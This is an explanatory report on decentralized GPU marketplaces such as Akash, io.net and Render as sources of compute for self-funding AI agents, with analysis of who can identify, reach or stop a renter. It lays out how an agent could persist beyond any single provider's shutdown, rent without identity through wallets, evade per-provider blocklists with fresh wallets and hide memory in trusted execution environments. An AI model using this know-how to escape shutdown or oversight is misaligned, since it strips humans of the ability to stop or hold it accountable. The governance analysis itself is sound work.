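# Decentralized GPU marketplaces as a source of compute for self-funding AI agents

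## What does a self-funding agent need, and what do these marketplaces sell?

A self-funding agent is an AI system that holds money and pays its own running costs from what it earns. It has to rent computers, and one possible source is a decentralized GPU marketplace, a network through which many independent owners rent out processors. A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records the matches between owners and renters or the payments. Akash, io.net and Render are examples. People who work on AI governance are interested in these networks because a program might be able to rent computing power there with no identifiable person behind it. Such a program would be hard to sue and possibly hard to switch off.

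### One agent and its bill

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program from February 2026, is an example of a self-funding agent. When first started, the program generates a wallet on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. It uses the wallet to obtain an access key for Conway Cloud, a server business, then starts work on an initial instruction from its human creator. It runs in a loop in which a language model receives the program's balance and history, picks an action, calls a tool and reads the result. As the balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero, which Conway Research calls dying.

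*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) pointed out that none of the parts was new. Wallets for agents already existed, and so did x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a bill that software can pay before trying again. Conway Research tied them together with the rule that the program must earn enough to keep running. Within days, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI are a step in the wrong direction.

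A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key can move the money. Agents that pay this way mostly use a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency. USDC, which the company Circle issues, tracks the US dollar. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) attributes this preference to agents' need for predictable prices, which most crypto tokens are too volatile to provide.

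With that money the agent must pay for a machine to run its own code. The loop needs little computing power, so an ordinary server is enough. The code usually comes in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so that it can start on any suitable machine. The agent also needs storage, because without its files it would lose its memory of what it was doing and perhaps its wallet key. It needs a network connection to find customers and deliver work.

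A self-funding agent also needs inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer and tends to be expensive. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post online by March 2026, Tiphis writes as an agent on Conway Cloud and lists server credits and inference as the two running costs. Another self-described agent, samiopenlife, puts inference at $30 a day in 2026 in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Readers have to take both accounts on trust, but the kinds of cost they list are plausible enough.

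An agent can get inference in two ways, which differ in who can cut it off. It can send each question to a company that runs the model and charges by the amount of text, but that company can close its account. Or it can take an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and run it on a rented GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that does many calculations at once. Large models are very slow without one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), notes that 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can serve DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Smaller models need far less hardware. A GPU marketplace matters to an agent mainly because an agent that rents its own GPU depends only on whoever controls the machine and the payment, and not on a model company.

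### Why a bank or an ordinary cloud is hard to use

Banks must carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity before or during service. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (text current on 20 July 2026) requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. US customers must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners may give a passport number. The bank must then form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, and must have a procedure for refusing or closing the account when it cannot.

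A program has no birth date or passport. A company could open the account and let the program use it, but the company would then be the customer. If the bank still cannot verify the company's identity, the rule directs it to the individuals who control the account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) likewise says that an agent inside a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

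Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires less identification than a bank does. Opening an account takes an email address, contact details, acceptance of a customer agreement, a valid payment method with a billing address, and a phone number that can receive a code. AWS states that it uses the phone number to verify identity and that the number must accept both calls and text messages. The applicant may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. The general list of requirements does not include a passport. AWS relies on the bank that issued the card and the company that issued the phone line to have done most of the identifying. The customer agreement is a separate difficulty, because a program cannot enter into a contract that a court would enforce against it.

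In practice, agents stop at these points and ask a human for help. 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that an agent signing up for a paid online service usually finds the sign-up page, calls a human, and waits while the human fills in the form, adds a card and passes the CAPTCHA. *A business with nobody at the desk* is Running Unattended's account of its own small business, which an AI operator ran in September 2026 on a $100 budget. A human had set up the accounts and handed over a prepaid card, because these were "bank-side things an AI legally can't do".

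Paying for services is getting easier for agents. On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, announced a tool that lets businesses charge agents in USDC per use, without a human signing up for a subscription or typing in a card number. The tool was then in closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers based in the United States (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). In the wallet design Cloudflare published in August, a person still owns and controls the account wallet, but gives the agent a smaller one with a fixed sum, such as ten dollars, that it can spend without asking (爱范儿).

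A bare crypto wallet does not depend on an account with a provider. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that whoever holds the key controls the funds, with no verified identity required, and that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules. However, Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, the issuers of the two main dollar stablecoins, can freeze their tokens, even in such a wallet, and do so at the request of sanctions authorities.

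### What the marketplaces sell

An agent that can pay only from a crypto wallet needs a seller that accepts payment without opening an account in somebody's name. Amazon is the opposite kind of seller. It runs the datacenters, sets the prices, signs the contract and keeps the customer's records, so the same company deals with a renter who misbehaves and with any authority that wants the renter removed.

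Vast.ai is a central broker. Outside owners list their machines, supply and demand set the price, and Vast.ai holds the customer accounts. In October 2026 its front page, *Rent GPUs*, advertised more than 20,000 GPUs in over 40 datacenters, a minimum purchase of $5 of credit, and a service with which agents "autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute". According to the same page, a renter must first add credit and get an access key from Vast.ai's console.

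In decentralized marketplaces, the GPUs also belong to many owners, but a blockchain does some of the bookkeeping that a broker would otherwise do. Xu proposes a pure version of this design, in which owners register their GPUs and prices on the blockchain, agents bid from their own wallets, and a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) allocates the machine and releases the payment. Xu doesn't report how any actual network works. A real marketplace may also have a company behind its website, a card processor, terms of service and an identity check, each of which adds a party that Xu's design leaves out.

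These marketplaces sell CPU and GPU time on other people's machines, largely on the basis of price. Akash has reported average savings of 70 to 85% against AWS. Allen and colleagues repeat this figure but argue that a low price per GPU-hour can mislead, because buyers need to know how much output they get per dollar. The machines are also usually connected over the public internet, which is slow by datacenter standards. This hinders the training of large models, where thousands of processors must exchange results constantly. It affects inference much less, especially when nobody is waiting for the reply, so these marketplaces would suit an agent working through a queue of documents overnight.

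The advertised size of these networks can also overstate how much hardware is active. io.net listed 327,000 registered devices, but Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day, depending on the measure. The larger number includes old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024. Revenue is small too. In these marketplaces, a lease is an agreement under which one provider (the person or company renting out the machine) runs one renter's workload at a set price. Akash took about $1 million in lease revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in the quarters after that. These markets are small, but a single agent does not need a large one.

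### Four levels of independence

How much such a market would change depends on how independent the agent already is. Qu and colleagues, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, offer the most careful scale for this, in a paper of April 2026. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that persists over time, keeps itself running by obtaining resources and deciding how to spend them, and makes and carries out its own plans online with no human needed to keep it going. The definition breaks into four properties. The agent works without real-time oversight; it gets and spends its own resources without a fixed human sponsor; it can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down; and it can change its own methods when conditions change. They reach this in four steps:

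- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent can browse, write code and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computers and the means of payment. Ending it is trivial: the sponsor stops the process or revokes the passwords. The AI behind Running Unattended belongs here, for all its freedom to choose what to sell.
- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent holds and spends its own funds, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run.
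- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent can rent a new machine, move its keys and memory there and carry on, so that the loss of one machine no longer ends it, provided new copies start faster than others shut them down.
- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies, tests the changes and keeps going as platforms and markets shift, whether or not its developer is still paying attention.

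Qu and colleagues accept that no level 4 agent exists yet, but they argue that the ingredients for one already exist and that such an agent is possible in the near term.

At Level 2, the agent has money, but its code runs on a particular host or behind an account that someone opened under a name. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point, because shutting down that instance stops the agent, whatever its balance. The coins would still be on the blockchain, with no running program to sign a payment. The machine's owner can also refuse to sell the agent more time, even if it can pay.

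Automaton fits the description closely, assuming it earns enough to cover its costs. It has a wallet, pays in stablecoins and, its makers say, needs no human to set up an account. It runs on Conway Cloud, whose creator announced the purchase of more physical servers for the service in the project's documentation. Christopher wrote that Conway Cloud's ability to sell computing at any meaningful scale without accounts or identity checks was still unverified. If Conway Cloud can do this, the agent doesn't need a bank or a sign-up form, but it still depends on a single provider. Automaton can start copies of itself in new sandboxes, which looks like level 3, but as long as the copies also run on Conway Cloud, that provider can shut them all down.

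A marketplace with many unrelated providers would be a way out of that position, if a wallet really were enough to rent from it.

### Who answers for the renter, and who for the machine

Whether a rental on these networks has an accountable counterparty involves two questions with different answers. An accountable counterparty is a party to the rental whom anyone can identify, reach and hold responsible, and critics and promoters both talk as if there were none.

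One question is who is legally responsible for what the renter does. If the workload sends fraudulent emails, for example, current law assigns liability to a person or a company. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide; nobody treated the chatbot as a defendant. Wu thinks existing rules work well enough when a company deploys an agent, and that the hard case is an anonymous developer whose agent runs on decentralized infrastructure. Allen and colleagues identify the same difficulty in financial regulation, which tends to target whoever operates a service. If an agent holds its own keys and no human directs its transactions, it is unclear against whom regulators could enforce the rules.

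The other question is who is responsible for the machine. A processor sits in a building, draws power from a supplier and reaches the internet through a carrier, and somebody pays for all of it. A network can have no owner even though every computer in it has one. Wu gives an example from October 2025, when a failure at AWS took down Coinbase, Robinhood and other trading platforms within minutes because they relied on it for hosting, while the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains kept running.

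So a renter may be untraceable even when the machine belongs to a well-known datacenter company, and a respectable university lab may never learn the name of the owner it rents from. Someone seeking compensation mainly needs to know who the renter is, but this may hardly matter to someone who wants the program stopped right away, because the machine's owner can shut it down without knowing who is renting it.

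Three tests distinguish these cases: whether anyone can identify the party as a legal person rather than only as a wallet address, whether anyone can reach it with a complaint or court order that it has reason to heed, and whether it can stop the workload. The tests apply to the developer, the provider, the marketplace company, the datacenter and the token issuer.

A party can pass some of these tests and fail others. Automaton's creator goes by Sigil in the project's documentation, which is a weak pass on identity. Sigil takes questions on the project's public page, which counts as reachable for a complaint, if not for a court order, and as the buyer of the servers can presumably turn them off. An anonymous developer who has kept a login to the agent's machine fails the first two tests but passes the third. Circle is publicly known and courts can reach it, but it fails the third test because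 it has no access to the server. It can freeze the agent's USDC, but the program will keep running until the server time it has already paid for runs out.

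## How does a rental on Akash work, and who can end it?

On Akash, a funded crypto wallet is enough to rent a machine, and the provider can usually end the rental with a single transaction. Anyone else who wants the renter's program stopped generally has to go through the provider. The main exception is when the renter has an account on the website run by Overclock Labs, the company that created Akash. The payment rules changed several times in 2026, so many older guides are now wrong about deposits and tokens.

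### From specification to running container

The renter first writes a specification in a format called SDL (Stack Definition Language). This file names a container image (the stored package from which a container starts) and states how much processing power, memory and storage the program needs and what the renter will pay. The renter submits the file with a deposit, as Akash Network's *Deployment Lifecycle* explains. The blockchain then publishes an order, which is an open request for bids.

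Each provider runs software that watches for orders. When the provider has room for one, the software reserves the capacity and sends a bid. The renter can compare bids by price, provider attributes such as location, and whether an auditor has vouched for the provider. The guide recommends checking for new bids every few seconds, which is easier for a program than for a person.

Accepting a bid creates a lease with no fixed end date. The provider then receives a manifest, the part of the specification that lists the images to run and the resources to give them. The provider's machines download the images and start the containers, and the renter gets web addresses for reaching them. A script can do everything on the renter's side, and the provider's software can bid without human approval.

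The effect of closing a lease depends on who closes it. If the renter closes only the lease, the chain automatically opens a new order and other providers can bid. If the renter closes the whole deployment, Akash's name for the overall job, the renter gets the unspent deposit back. If the provider closes the lease, the chain pauses the job and opens no new order, so the renter has to send a message to restart the bidding. Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management*, an older guide, adds that the unspent deposit stays in escrow until the renter closes the deployment, because the provider isn't allowed to close it.

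This could leave a self-funding agent unable to act if its only running copy was in that container. The deposit stays in escrow unless another copy of the agent, or a person, has the wallet key and can sign the message.

### What the deposit buys

A renter's $5 deposit lasts 100 hours, or a little over four days, on a machine that costs $0.05 an hour. At $1 an hour, it lasts five hours.

The chain measures rental time in blocks, the batches in which it records transactions. A new block comes about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, so $0.05 an hour is about $0.000083 per block. At that rate, a $5 deposit pays for 60,000 blocks, or about 100 hours. If blocks take 6.1 seconds, a figure in the older guide, the deposit lasts nearly 102 hours. The difference is small, but an agent that plans to top up at the last moment has to check the block count as well as the time.

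The provider can withdraw its earnings while the lease runs. When the escrow reaches zero, the chain closes the lease for insufficient funds, even if the two sides had agreed on a notice period. The renter can prevent this by adding money in time. Akash Network's *Automatic Escrow Top Up* proposed a program to refill low balances for users of the company's managed wallets, evidently because renters often forgot to do so.

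Akash Network lets several parties, not just the renter, pay into a deployment's escrow without gaining control of the program. Its announcement mentions "automated agent funding mechanisms" as a use. An investigator who traces a deposit may therefore find a sponsor who has no login and no control over the program.

### ACT and AKT

Renters now pay in ACT (Akash Compute Token), a credit worth about one dollar of computing. Akash completed the change on 23 March 2026. Before that, renters could pay in AKT, the network's original token, whose price is volatile, or in approved stablecoins such as USDC. According to Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, stablecoin payments increased revenue but reduced demand for AKT. ACT addresses this by keeping prices stable for renters while requiring someone to give up AKT to create each credit.

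In the proposal's example, a renter exchanges $1,000 worth of AKT, which is 877.19 AKT at a price of $1.14, for 1,000 ACT. As the renter uses the machine, the chain destroys the ACT and pays the provider in AKT at the current price. The full payment is worth $1,000 when it is made, so the provider gets 666.67 AKT if the price has risen to $1.50, or 1,111.11 AKT if it has fallen to $0.90. Holders of AKT bear the difference, because the token's supply shrinks if the price has risen and grows if it has fallen.

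Akash first tested the system in public. Testers ran 52 scenarios in the two weeks ending on 4 March 2026, according to Javed's post on the company's blog, *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*.

AKT traded at $0.61 on 3 November 2026, according to *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026). At that price, a $5 deposit takes about 8.2 AKT, before the proposal's 0.25% conversion charge.

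The change lets an agent budget in dollars, but an agent that earns USDC apparently has to buy AKT before it can rent, which adds an exchange to the services it depends on. ACT credits aren't transferable, so the agent can't sell leftover credits or pass them to another agent. It can only spend them on Akash or change them back into AKT at the current price.

The AKT that renters give up goes into a reserve, and if the reserve's value falls below 90% of the value of the ACT in circulation, the chain stops creating ACT. The proposal would let renters pay directly in AKT until the reserve recovers, and existing leases would normally keep paying out. The halt applies to every renter at once, so nobody can use it against a single agent.

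### Renting with a wallet or with an account

A renter can sign its own transactions or have a company sign them, and this choice largely determines whether anyone knows who the renter is.

In the wallet-only route, the renter holds its own key and funds each deployment itself. It can use akt, a command-line program that Akash made its standard tool on 8 October 2026, or Console Air, a web interface. Akash Network moved the features for people with their own wallets to Console Air on 18 May 2026. Console Air is open source, and anyone can host a copy. According to Akash Network's *Console Split*, it works with a wallet signature and requires no email sign-up or payment card. The chain checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet has enough money, but these checks don't establish who holds the key or whether the holder is a person.

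Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* describes this route as a few commands that turn AKT into ACT, create a deployment, add money to its escrow, and close the deployment. An agent that can run a command-line program can do all of this.

Customers who take the account route use the managed Console, a website that Overclock Labs hosts, or its API, which lets software place the same orders. They pay in dollars and never handle a token. Akash Network's *How Funding Works* lists three sources of credit: a free trial that needs no card, a card payment, and coupon codes. Console turns the credit into ACT and keeps the customer's deployments funded. These customers had to choose a deposit for each job, with a minimum of $5 according to the API guide, until Akash finished removing that step on 9 September 2026.

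| | Wallet alone | Managed Console or its API |
|---|---|---|
| What the renter presents | A valid signature from a funded wallet | An account and, for most continued use, a card or coupon |
| Who signs the transactions | The renter | Console, for the renter |
| Who keeps the escrow filled | The renter or a sponsor | Console, from the account's credit |
| Who can end a lease | The renter or the provider | Also Overclock Labs, through the wallet it manages |

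As with AWS, the card issuer has probably done most of the identity checks, but an agent can still place orders using somebody else's card.

A renter with its own wallet can use a home-supplied GPU without giving a name, but Overclock Labs asks for more from the people who supply one. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 18 February, cover owners who offer one of two models of Nvidia gaming GPU through Akash Homenode. These owners must give their name, email address and wallet address, choose a password, and confirm that they are old enough to make a contract. They also promise that their details are accurate, though the sign-up list doesn't include an identity document. The terms exclude people from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and other sanctioned places.

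To a provider, a renter is a wallet address, even if the renter is a Console customer, because Console places the order from a managed wallet. Overclock Labs can match a managed wallet's address to an account. If the renter made the wallet itself, an investigator would have to start by tracing where the wallet's AKT came from.

### Levangie Labs' agents

Akash promotes one case of agents that rent machines for themselves on its blog. Javed's *Why Levangie Labs Chose Akash to Power the First Semi-Autonomous AI Organization* describes a business that builds agents to run company operations. When one of these agents detects more work than it can handle, it calls Akash's API to add computing capacity, and it gives the capacity back when demand falls. Javed calls this "agents scaling agents" and writes that no human takes part.

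The article is marketing, and it doesn't give the number of machines, the amount spent or how long the system has run. The technical claim is still easy to believe, because the API exists for this purpose. An earlier edition of Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* dates the API's completion to 28 May 2025 and describes it as a tool for customers who pay by card and whose programs need to grow and shrink with demand.

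Levangie Labs, the company behind these agents, has a named founder, Brayden Levangie, and clients in healthcare, property and financial advice. If an agent rented ten machines and used them to send spam, a victim would know which company to contact. Javed also argues that Akash frees the agents from any single point of failure, because many providers share the work. That is true of the hardware, but if the agents order through one Console account, as the description of the API suggests, closing that account could stop them all.

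### What a provider can refuse or end

A provider can decline an order by not bidding on it. The order's identifier includes the renter's wallet address, so the provider can avoid an address that has caused trouble before. This filter is weak because a renter can create a new wallet, with no history, for free.

Once a lease is running, the provider can close it by closing its own bid. Akash Network's *Lease Management*, the current guide, gives the command and four reason codes:

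- 10000: the program or its environment is unstable.
- 10001: the provider is retiring the capacity as planned.
- 10002: the provider gives no specific reason.
- 10003: the renter did not send a manifest in time.

None of the codes stands for fraud, abuse or a court order. A provider that shuts down a phishing site would presumably choose 10002. The provider doesn't have to prove anything, and no one reviews the closing before it takes effect. Since 10 June 2026 Akash has shown renters the reason for a closing. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) explains that renters often blamed the provider when their money had run out or their own container had failed.

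When a provider closes a lease without warning, even just to replace a disk, it can destroy an honest renter's data. Akash therefore added an optional notice period through Akash Enhancement Proposal 82 (AEP-82). It was ready on 11 June 2026. According to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a renter can ask for a minimum notice period, between one hour and 30 days, in its specification. Providers that offer less, or no notice at all, can't bid on that order. The period in the winning bid becomes part of the lease.

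Suppose the period is 24 hours and the provider wants its machine back. At noon on Monday, the provider starts the period by sending a message with one of the reason codes. The chain will reject any attempt by the provider to close the lease before noon on Tuesday. Until then, the renter can leave at any time but pays the full price while it stays, which comes to $1.20 for all 24 hours at $0.05 an hour. After the deadline, either side can close the lease.

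An agent could use that day to copy its files and rent another machine. However, few providers may be willing to offer the notice. According to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, the setting is off by default and applies to all of a provider's bids once it is on. Version 0.1.1 of akt can't send the message that starts the notice period. The chain rejects a closing without that message, so a provider using only akt could promise notice and then be unable to end the lease. The guide advises providers to turn the setting on only if they have another supported way to send the message.

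The notice period also applies only to the record on the chain. The provider still controls the hardware and can stop the renter's program by deleting the container or cutting the power. The older provider guide describes leases that stay active on the chain although nothing is running on the provider's machine. In that case, the escrow presumably keeps paying until the renter closes the lease or the deposit runs out.

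### When the provider learns what it is running

Providers learn which image they will run only after a renter has accepted their bid. In the API guide, the renter submits the manifest, which names the image, with the request that creates the lease. Reason code 10003, which lets a provider close a lease over a missing manifest, is further evidence, because no lease could lack a manifest if the manifest had to come first.

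A provider can't screen images before it commits itself, because it bases its bid on a quantity of hardware, a price and a wallet address. It can see the image's name only after the manifest arrives. A sample manifest in the older guide, for instance, names an image of a Super Mario game. The provider can then check the name against a list of unwanted images and close the lease if it matches.

Providers can automate this. The current guide warns against using the old software and recommends a separate restricted key, exact allow or deny rules, a record of every transaction and a trial run. It leaves the choice of images to the provider. Akash Network's *Akash Provider Console 1.0* (2024) also listed content moderation among the features Akash planned to add to its provider management tool over time.

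Late screening does little harm when the provider can close a lease immediately. If a program checks the list every five minutes, an unwanted container runs for five minutes at most, and the provider loses only the rent it would have earned. Late screening is a much bigger problem with AEP-82, because a provider that offers 24 hours' notice commits to it in its bid, before it knows the image. If the image turns out to be on the provider's list, the chain still enforces the notice period, and the specification makes no exception for illegal content. Providers that care about screening therefore have a reason not to offer notice.

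Image names are also poor evidence of what a program does. A general-purpose image that contains a programming language and little else could run a university's climate model or an agent that writes fraudulent emails. A list works best against well-known packages that providers already dislike. A provider would more likely learn of a badly behaved agent through complaints about its traffic.

Since 17 July 2026, renters have also been able to request a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* lists this feature as completed for providers with suitable hardware. A provider can't inspect the memory of a container running in a TEE for signs of abuse, but it can still shut the container down.

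### What the rest of the network could change

According to a diagram in AEP-82, a lease ends when the renter closes it, the provider closes it, or the escrow account closes. The escrow account closes when the money runs out or the renter ends the whole deployment. The diagram shows no way for a validator, a token holder or Overclock Labs to end somebody else's lease. Akash's published lease rules also don't describe a network-wide list of barred renters. Each provider can keep its own list, but a renter removed by one provider can ask another.

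Validators check transactions and add blocks to the chain. The tracker NodeStake lists 90 active validators. Five of them control a third of the staked AKT (tokens that holders have locked up to back validators), and eight control half. On blockchains of Akash's type, a block needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so about five validators acting together could halt the chain. That would stop new leases and payments for everyone, but containers already running would stay on until their providers shut them down.

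Validators could in principle leave one wallet's transactions out of the blocks, but this would last only if the large validators coordinated. The renter could then not top up the escrow from that wallet, and its leases would end when the deposits ran out. Someone else could still pay into the escrow, and the renter could open new leases from another wallet.

Token holders have more formal power, because they can vote to replace the software. Valopers' *Akash Mainnet 14 Upgrade* (2025) records that in October 2025 they considered a proposal to move the whole network to a new version at block 23,939,793. Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14* lists a faster voting procedure for urgent changes among the upgrade's results. Token holders could vote to change the limits of the notice period, or to adopt software that rejects orders from listed wallets, though a renter who can make new wallets could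 evade such a list. To keep out a particular person or program, Akash would need to tie each wallet to something harder to replace, such as a verified identity, which would end wallet-only renting.

Overclock Labs can't close a lease that belongs to a wallet it doesn't manage, and shutting down its website wouldn't affect copies of Console Air on other people's computers. Its influence comes mostly from funding Akash's development. In Akash Network's *Cosmos SDK v0.53 Migration*, a request for community funding, the company wrote that it had paid for development since 2016 and was still covering most of the cost. A proposal to check renters' identities would be much more likely to succeed with Overclock Labs' support.

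The network's move to another blockchain illustrates this influence. In October 2025 the founder, Greg Osuri, announced that Akash would leave its own chain, and The Block reported that he called Solana, a large public blockchain, a "strong contender" to replace it. According to Daodu, the token holders agreed in a vote that ended on 2 November 2026, with 97.3% backing Proposal 346 on a turnout of 69.4%.

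That vote covers only the AKT token, which gets a Solana version and a one-way bridge that stays open for two years. Moving the marketplace needs another proposal, for which Akash had set no timetable as of early November. The plan calls for a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. If the marketplace moves, Solana's validators will record its leases instead of Akash's. Providers will still run the containers on their own machines and be able to turn them off.

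## What do io.net and Render ask of a renter?

io.net and Render both require an account, so neither has an equivalent of Akash's wallet-only route. For io.net, an email address and a one-time code can be enough. Dispersed, Render's general computing service, asks for a legal name, nationality, home address and normally a payment card, and may also ask for documents.

### What io.net announced

On 25 March 2026, io.net announced Agent Cloud, a service through which AI agents can rent machines. In its press release, which The Green Sheet reprinted as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), io.net called the service Agent Compute and promised that agents could set up GPUs "without human intervention". Gaurav Sharma, io.net's chief executive, said agents still depended on humans for infrastructure and that this would hold them back as they became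 more capable. The service was in early access at the time.

A post on io.net's blog the same day went further. Its opening, on the blog's *Ai Infrastructure Compute* page, lists logins, KYC verification and approval workflows as barriers that require a person, and promises to "remove the need for a human in the equation". BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a vendor's blog post from May, repeated that agents can authenticate without KYC and claimed that every earlier marketplace, including Akash, had assumed a human user. The claim about Akash is doubtful, because Akash already had an API for automated orders.

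In the press release's more modest example, an agent starts a group of GPUs, processes some data and shuts the machines down, while its developer sets spending limits. Agent Cloud saves the developer the work of comparing prices and configuring servers, but the developer still owns the account.

### What the documentation requires

io.net's Agent Cloud is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to call outside tools. Once connected, an agent can look up hardware, get a price, start a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one), extend the rental and end it. The guide, *Agent Cloud*, lists 18 tools, and none of them opens an account or creates an API key.

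To connect an agent, a developer pastes in a personal API key from the io.net dashboard. The key is a secret string that links each request to an account. If it is missing or wrong, the request fails.

io.net's *Getting Started with CaaS API* describes two ways to get a key. The account holder can create one on a web page, or copy a session token out of the browser's developer tools and send it with a request for a key. The token lasts 21 days and also comes from a logged-in session, so both methods start from an existing account.

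The key in the guide's example has an expiry date. An agent that controls the login could presumably replace the key by itself, but an agent that has only the key has to wait for whoever holds the login to replace it.

According to io.net's *Create Account*, a new customer signs up through Google, Apple, GitHub, Hugging Face, X or Worldcoin, or enters an email address and the code io.net sends to it. This is easier than signing up for AWS because the steps don't include an identity document, a phone number or a payment card. An agent that can read its own email could probably complete them, unless the website also tests for bots.

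The announcement is therefore correct that an agent can rent from io.net without passing a KYC check, at least at sign-up. But human customers go through the same short sign-up, so Agent Cloud isn't the reason. An agent still needs somebody to open an account for it.

### An x402 top-up, step by step

Agent Cloud does automate payment. According to io.net's payment *Overview* (rates current as of October 2026), renters can pay for computing only with IO Credits, which are prepaid and worth one dollar each. A rental runs until the renter stops it or the credits run out.

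Suppose an agent has a valid key but too few credits for the container it wants. *Agent Cloud* documents the following exchange:

1. The agent calls the tool that deploys a container, specifying the hardware and a location.
2. The server replies with the status "payment_required" and a bill in the x402 format. The bill gives an amount, a token, a blockchain and an address to pay.
3. The agent converts the amount, which the bill states in the token's smallest unit. For USDC this is a millionth of a coin, so "3820000" means 3.82 USDC.
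4. The agent's wallet sends exactly 3.82 USDC to the address on Solana, in a single transfer.
5. io.net adds the credits to the account. The agent repeats its original call, and this time the balance is sufficient.

The agent has to use the address on the current bill, since io.net warns against reusing one from an earlier call. If the agent sends too little, io.net holds the money and adds no credits until the rest arrives.

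The bill also lists a shortfall, which is the cost minus the balance, and a quote, which adds the payment provider's fee and is never less than $1. A careless program could confuse the two, but the agent has to pay the quote. If it is 40 cents short, for example, it pays $1, and whatever remains after the fee stays in the account as credit.

An agent can use the same exchange to extend its rental and keep its own machine running. io.net's *What payment methods does io.net accept*, a marketing FAQ from April 2026, lists an H100 at $2.20 an hour and an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, at $0.18. At those prices, 3.82 USDC would cover at most about 1.7 hours on the H100, or about 21 hours on the RTX 4090.

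That FAQ is unreliable on payment rules because it contradicts io.net's own documentation. The documentation's figures below come from the *Overview*, *Card Payments FAQs*, *Agent Cloud* and *IO Credits*.

| | Marketing FAQ, April 2026 | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for paying by card | None | 5% |
| Smallest top-up | $10 | $10 by card, $1 through x402 |
| Expiry of purchased credits | Never | 12 months after purchase |

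The documentation isn't entirely consistent about fees either. The *Overview* lists no fee for USDC top-ups, but the x402 quote includes one, so an agent should budget from the bill it receives.

In the simplest use of x402, a server sells to anyone who pays. io.net's server also requires a key to identify the account that is short of credits, and the payment tops up that account. An agent with enough funds but no key would get an error message instead of a request for payment.

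After the transfer, the agent's money is a balance in io.net's records. Akash automatically refunds the unspent deposit when a renter closes a deployment. According to *IO Credits*, io.net instead returns unused funds as credits, and its finance team reviews every request to withdraw purchased credits, typically within three to seven business days. If io.net locked an agent out of its account, the agent would presumably have to ask that team for its money.

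### What io.net can see and stop

All Agent Cloud calls pass through a server that io.net hosts, so io.net can tell which account ordered which machine and can refuse further orders. It can probably also end a running rental, because the command to destroy one goes through the same server. Even if io.net only disabled the agent's key, the agent could no longer add credits through Agent Cloud, however much USDC it had, and its machine would stop when its credits ran out.

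io.net, inc. runs the website, according to its *Privacy Policy*, which took effect on 14 September 2023. The policy gives an address on Broadway in New York, so people and courts have a place to send complaints and orders. Under the policy, the company may collect names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, record IP addresses automatically, and disclose personal information without notice when the law requires it.

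If the police asked who had rented a particular machine, io.net might be able to provide an email address, some IP addresses and the wallet used to pay. That would often be enough to find an ordinary developer. If an agent had signed up by itself from another rented server, the IP address would lead to that server's owner, and the police would have to ask that company who had rented the server.

io.net does check payments. The April FAQ, *What payment methods does io.net accept*, lists risk scoring based on IP addresses, a limit of five transactions an hour for new accounts, and a manual review of first deposits of $1,000 or more. io.net also refuses cards from North Korea, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Russia. The FAQ doesn't mention a similar exclusion for crypto, which it recommends for international payments.

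These checks are mainly meant to catch payment fraud, and a small agent would rarely trigger them. Five top-ups of $1 would cover more than two hours on an H100 at the FAQ's price, so even the hourly limit wouldn't stop an agent from keeping one GPU running.

io.net is much stricter with customers who want to pay later. They must be companies that spend at least $5,000 a month, pass a credit check and sign a master agreement. This makes commercial sense, because io.net could lose money if such a customer disappeared. A customer who pays in advance poses little financial risk, so io.net has less reason to find out who it is.

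### From rendering images to renting machines

Render began as a network for rendering, which means turning a 3D scene into finished images. An artist submits a scene, an operator's GPU processes it with rendering software, and the artist gets the images back. An agent couldn't run inside a job like this, because the artist supplies the scene but not the program that processes it.

Dispersed, also called the Render Network – Compute Subnet, is the part of Render that takes general and AI computing jobs. Its customers reach an operator's machine through Docker or Kubernetes, which are tools for running containers, and may get administrator rights. They could run an agent's loop or an open-weight model there.

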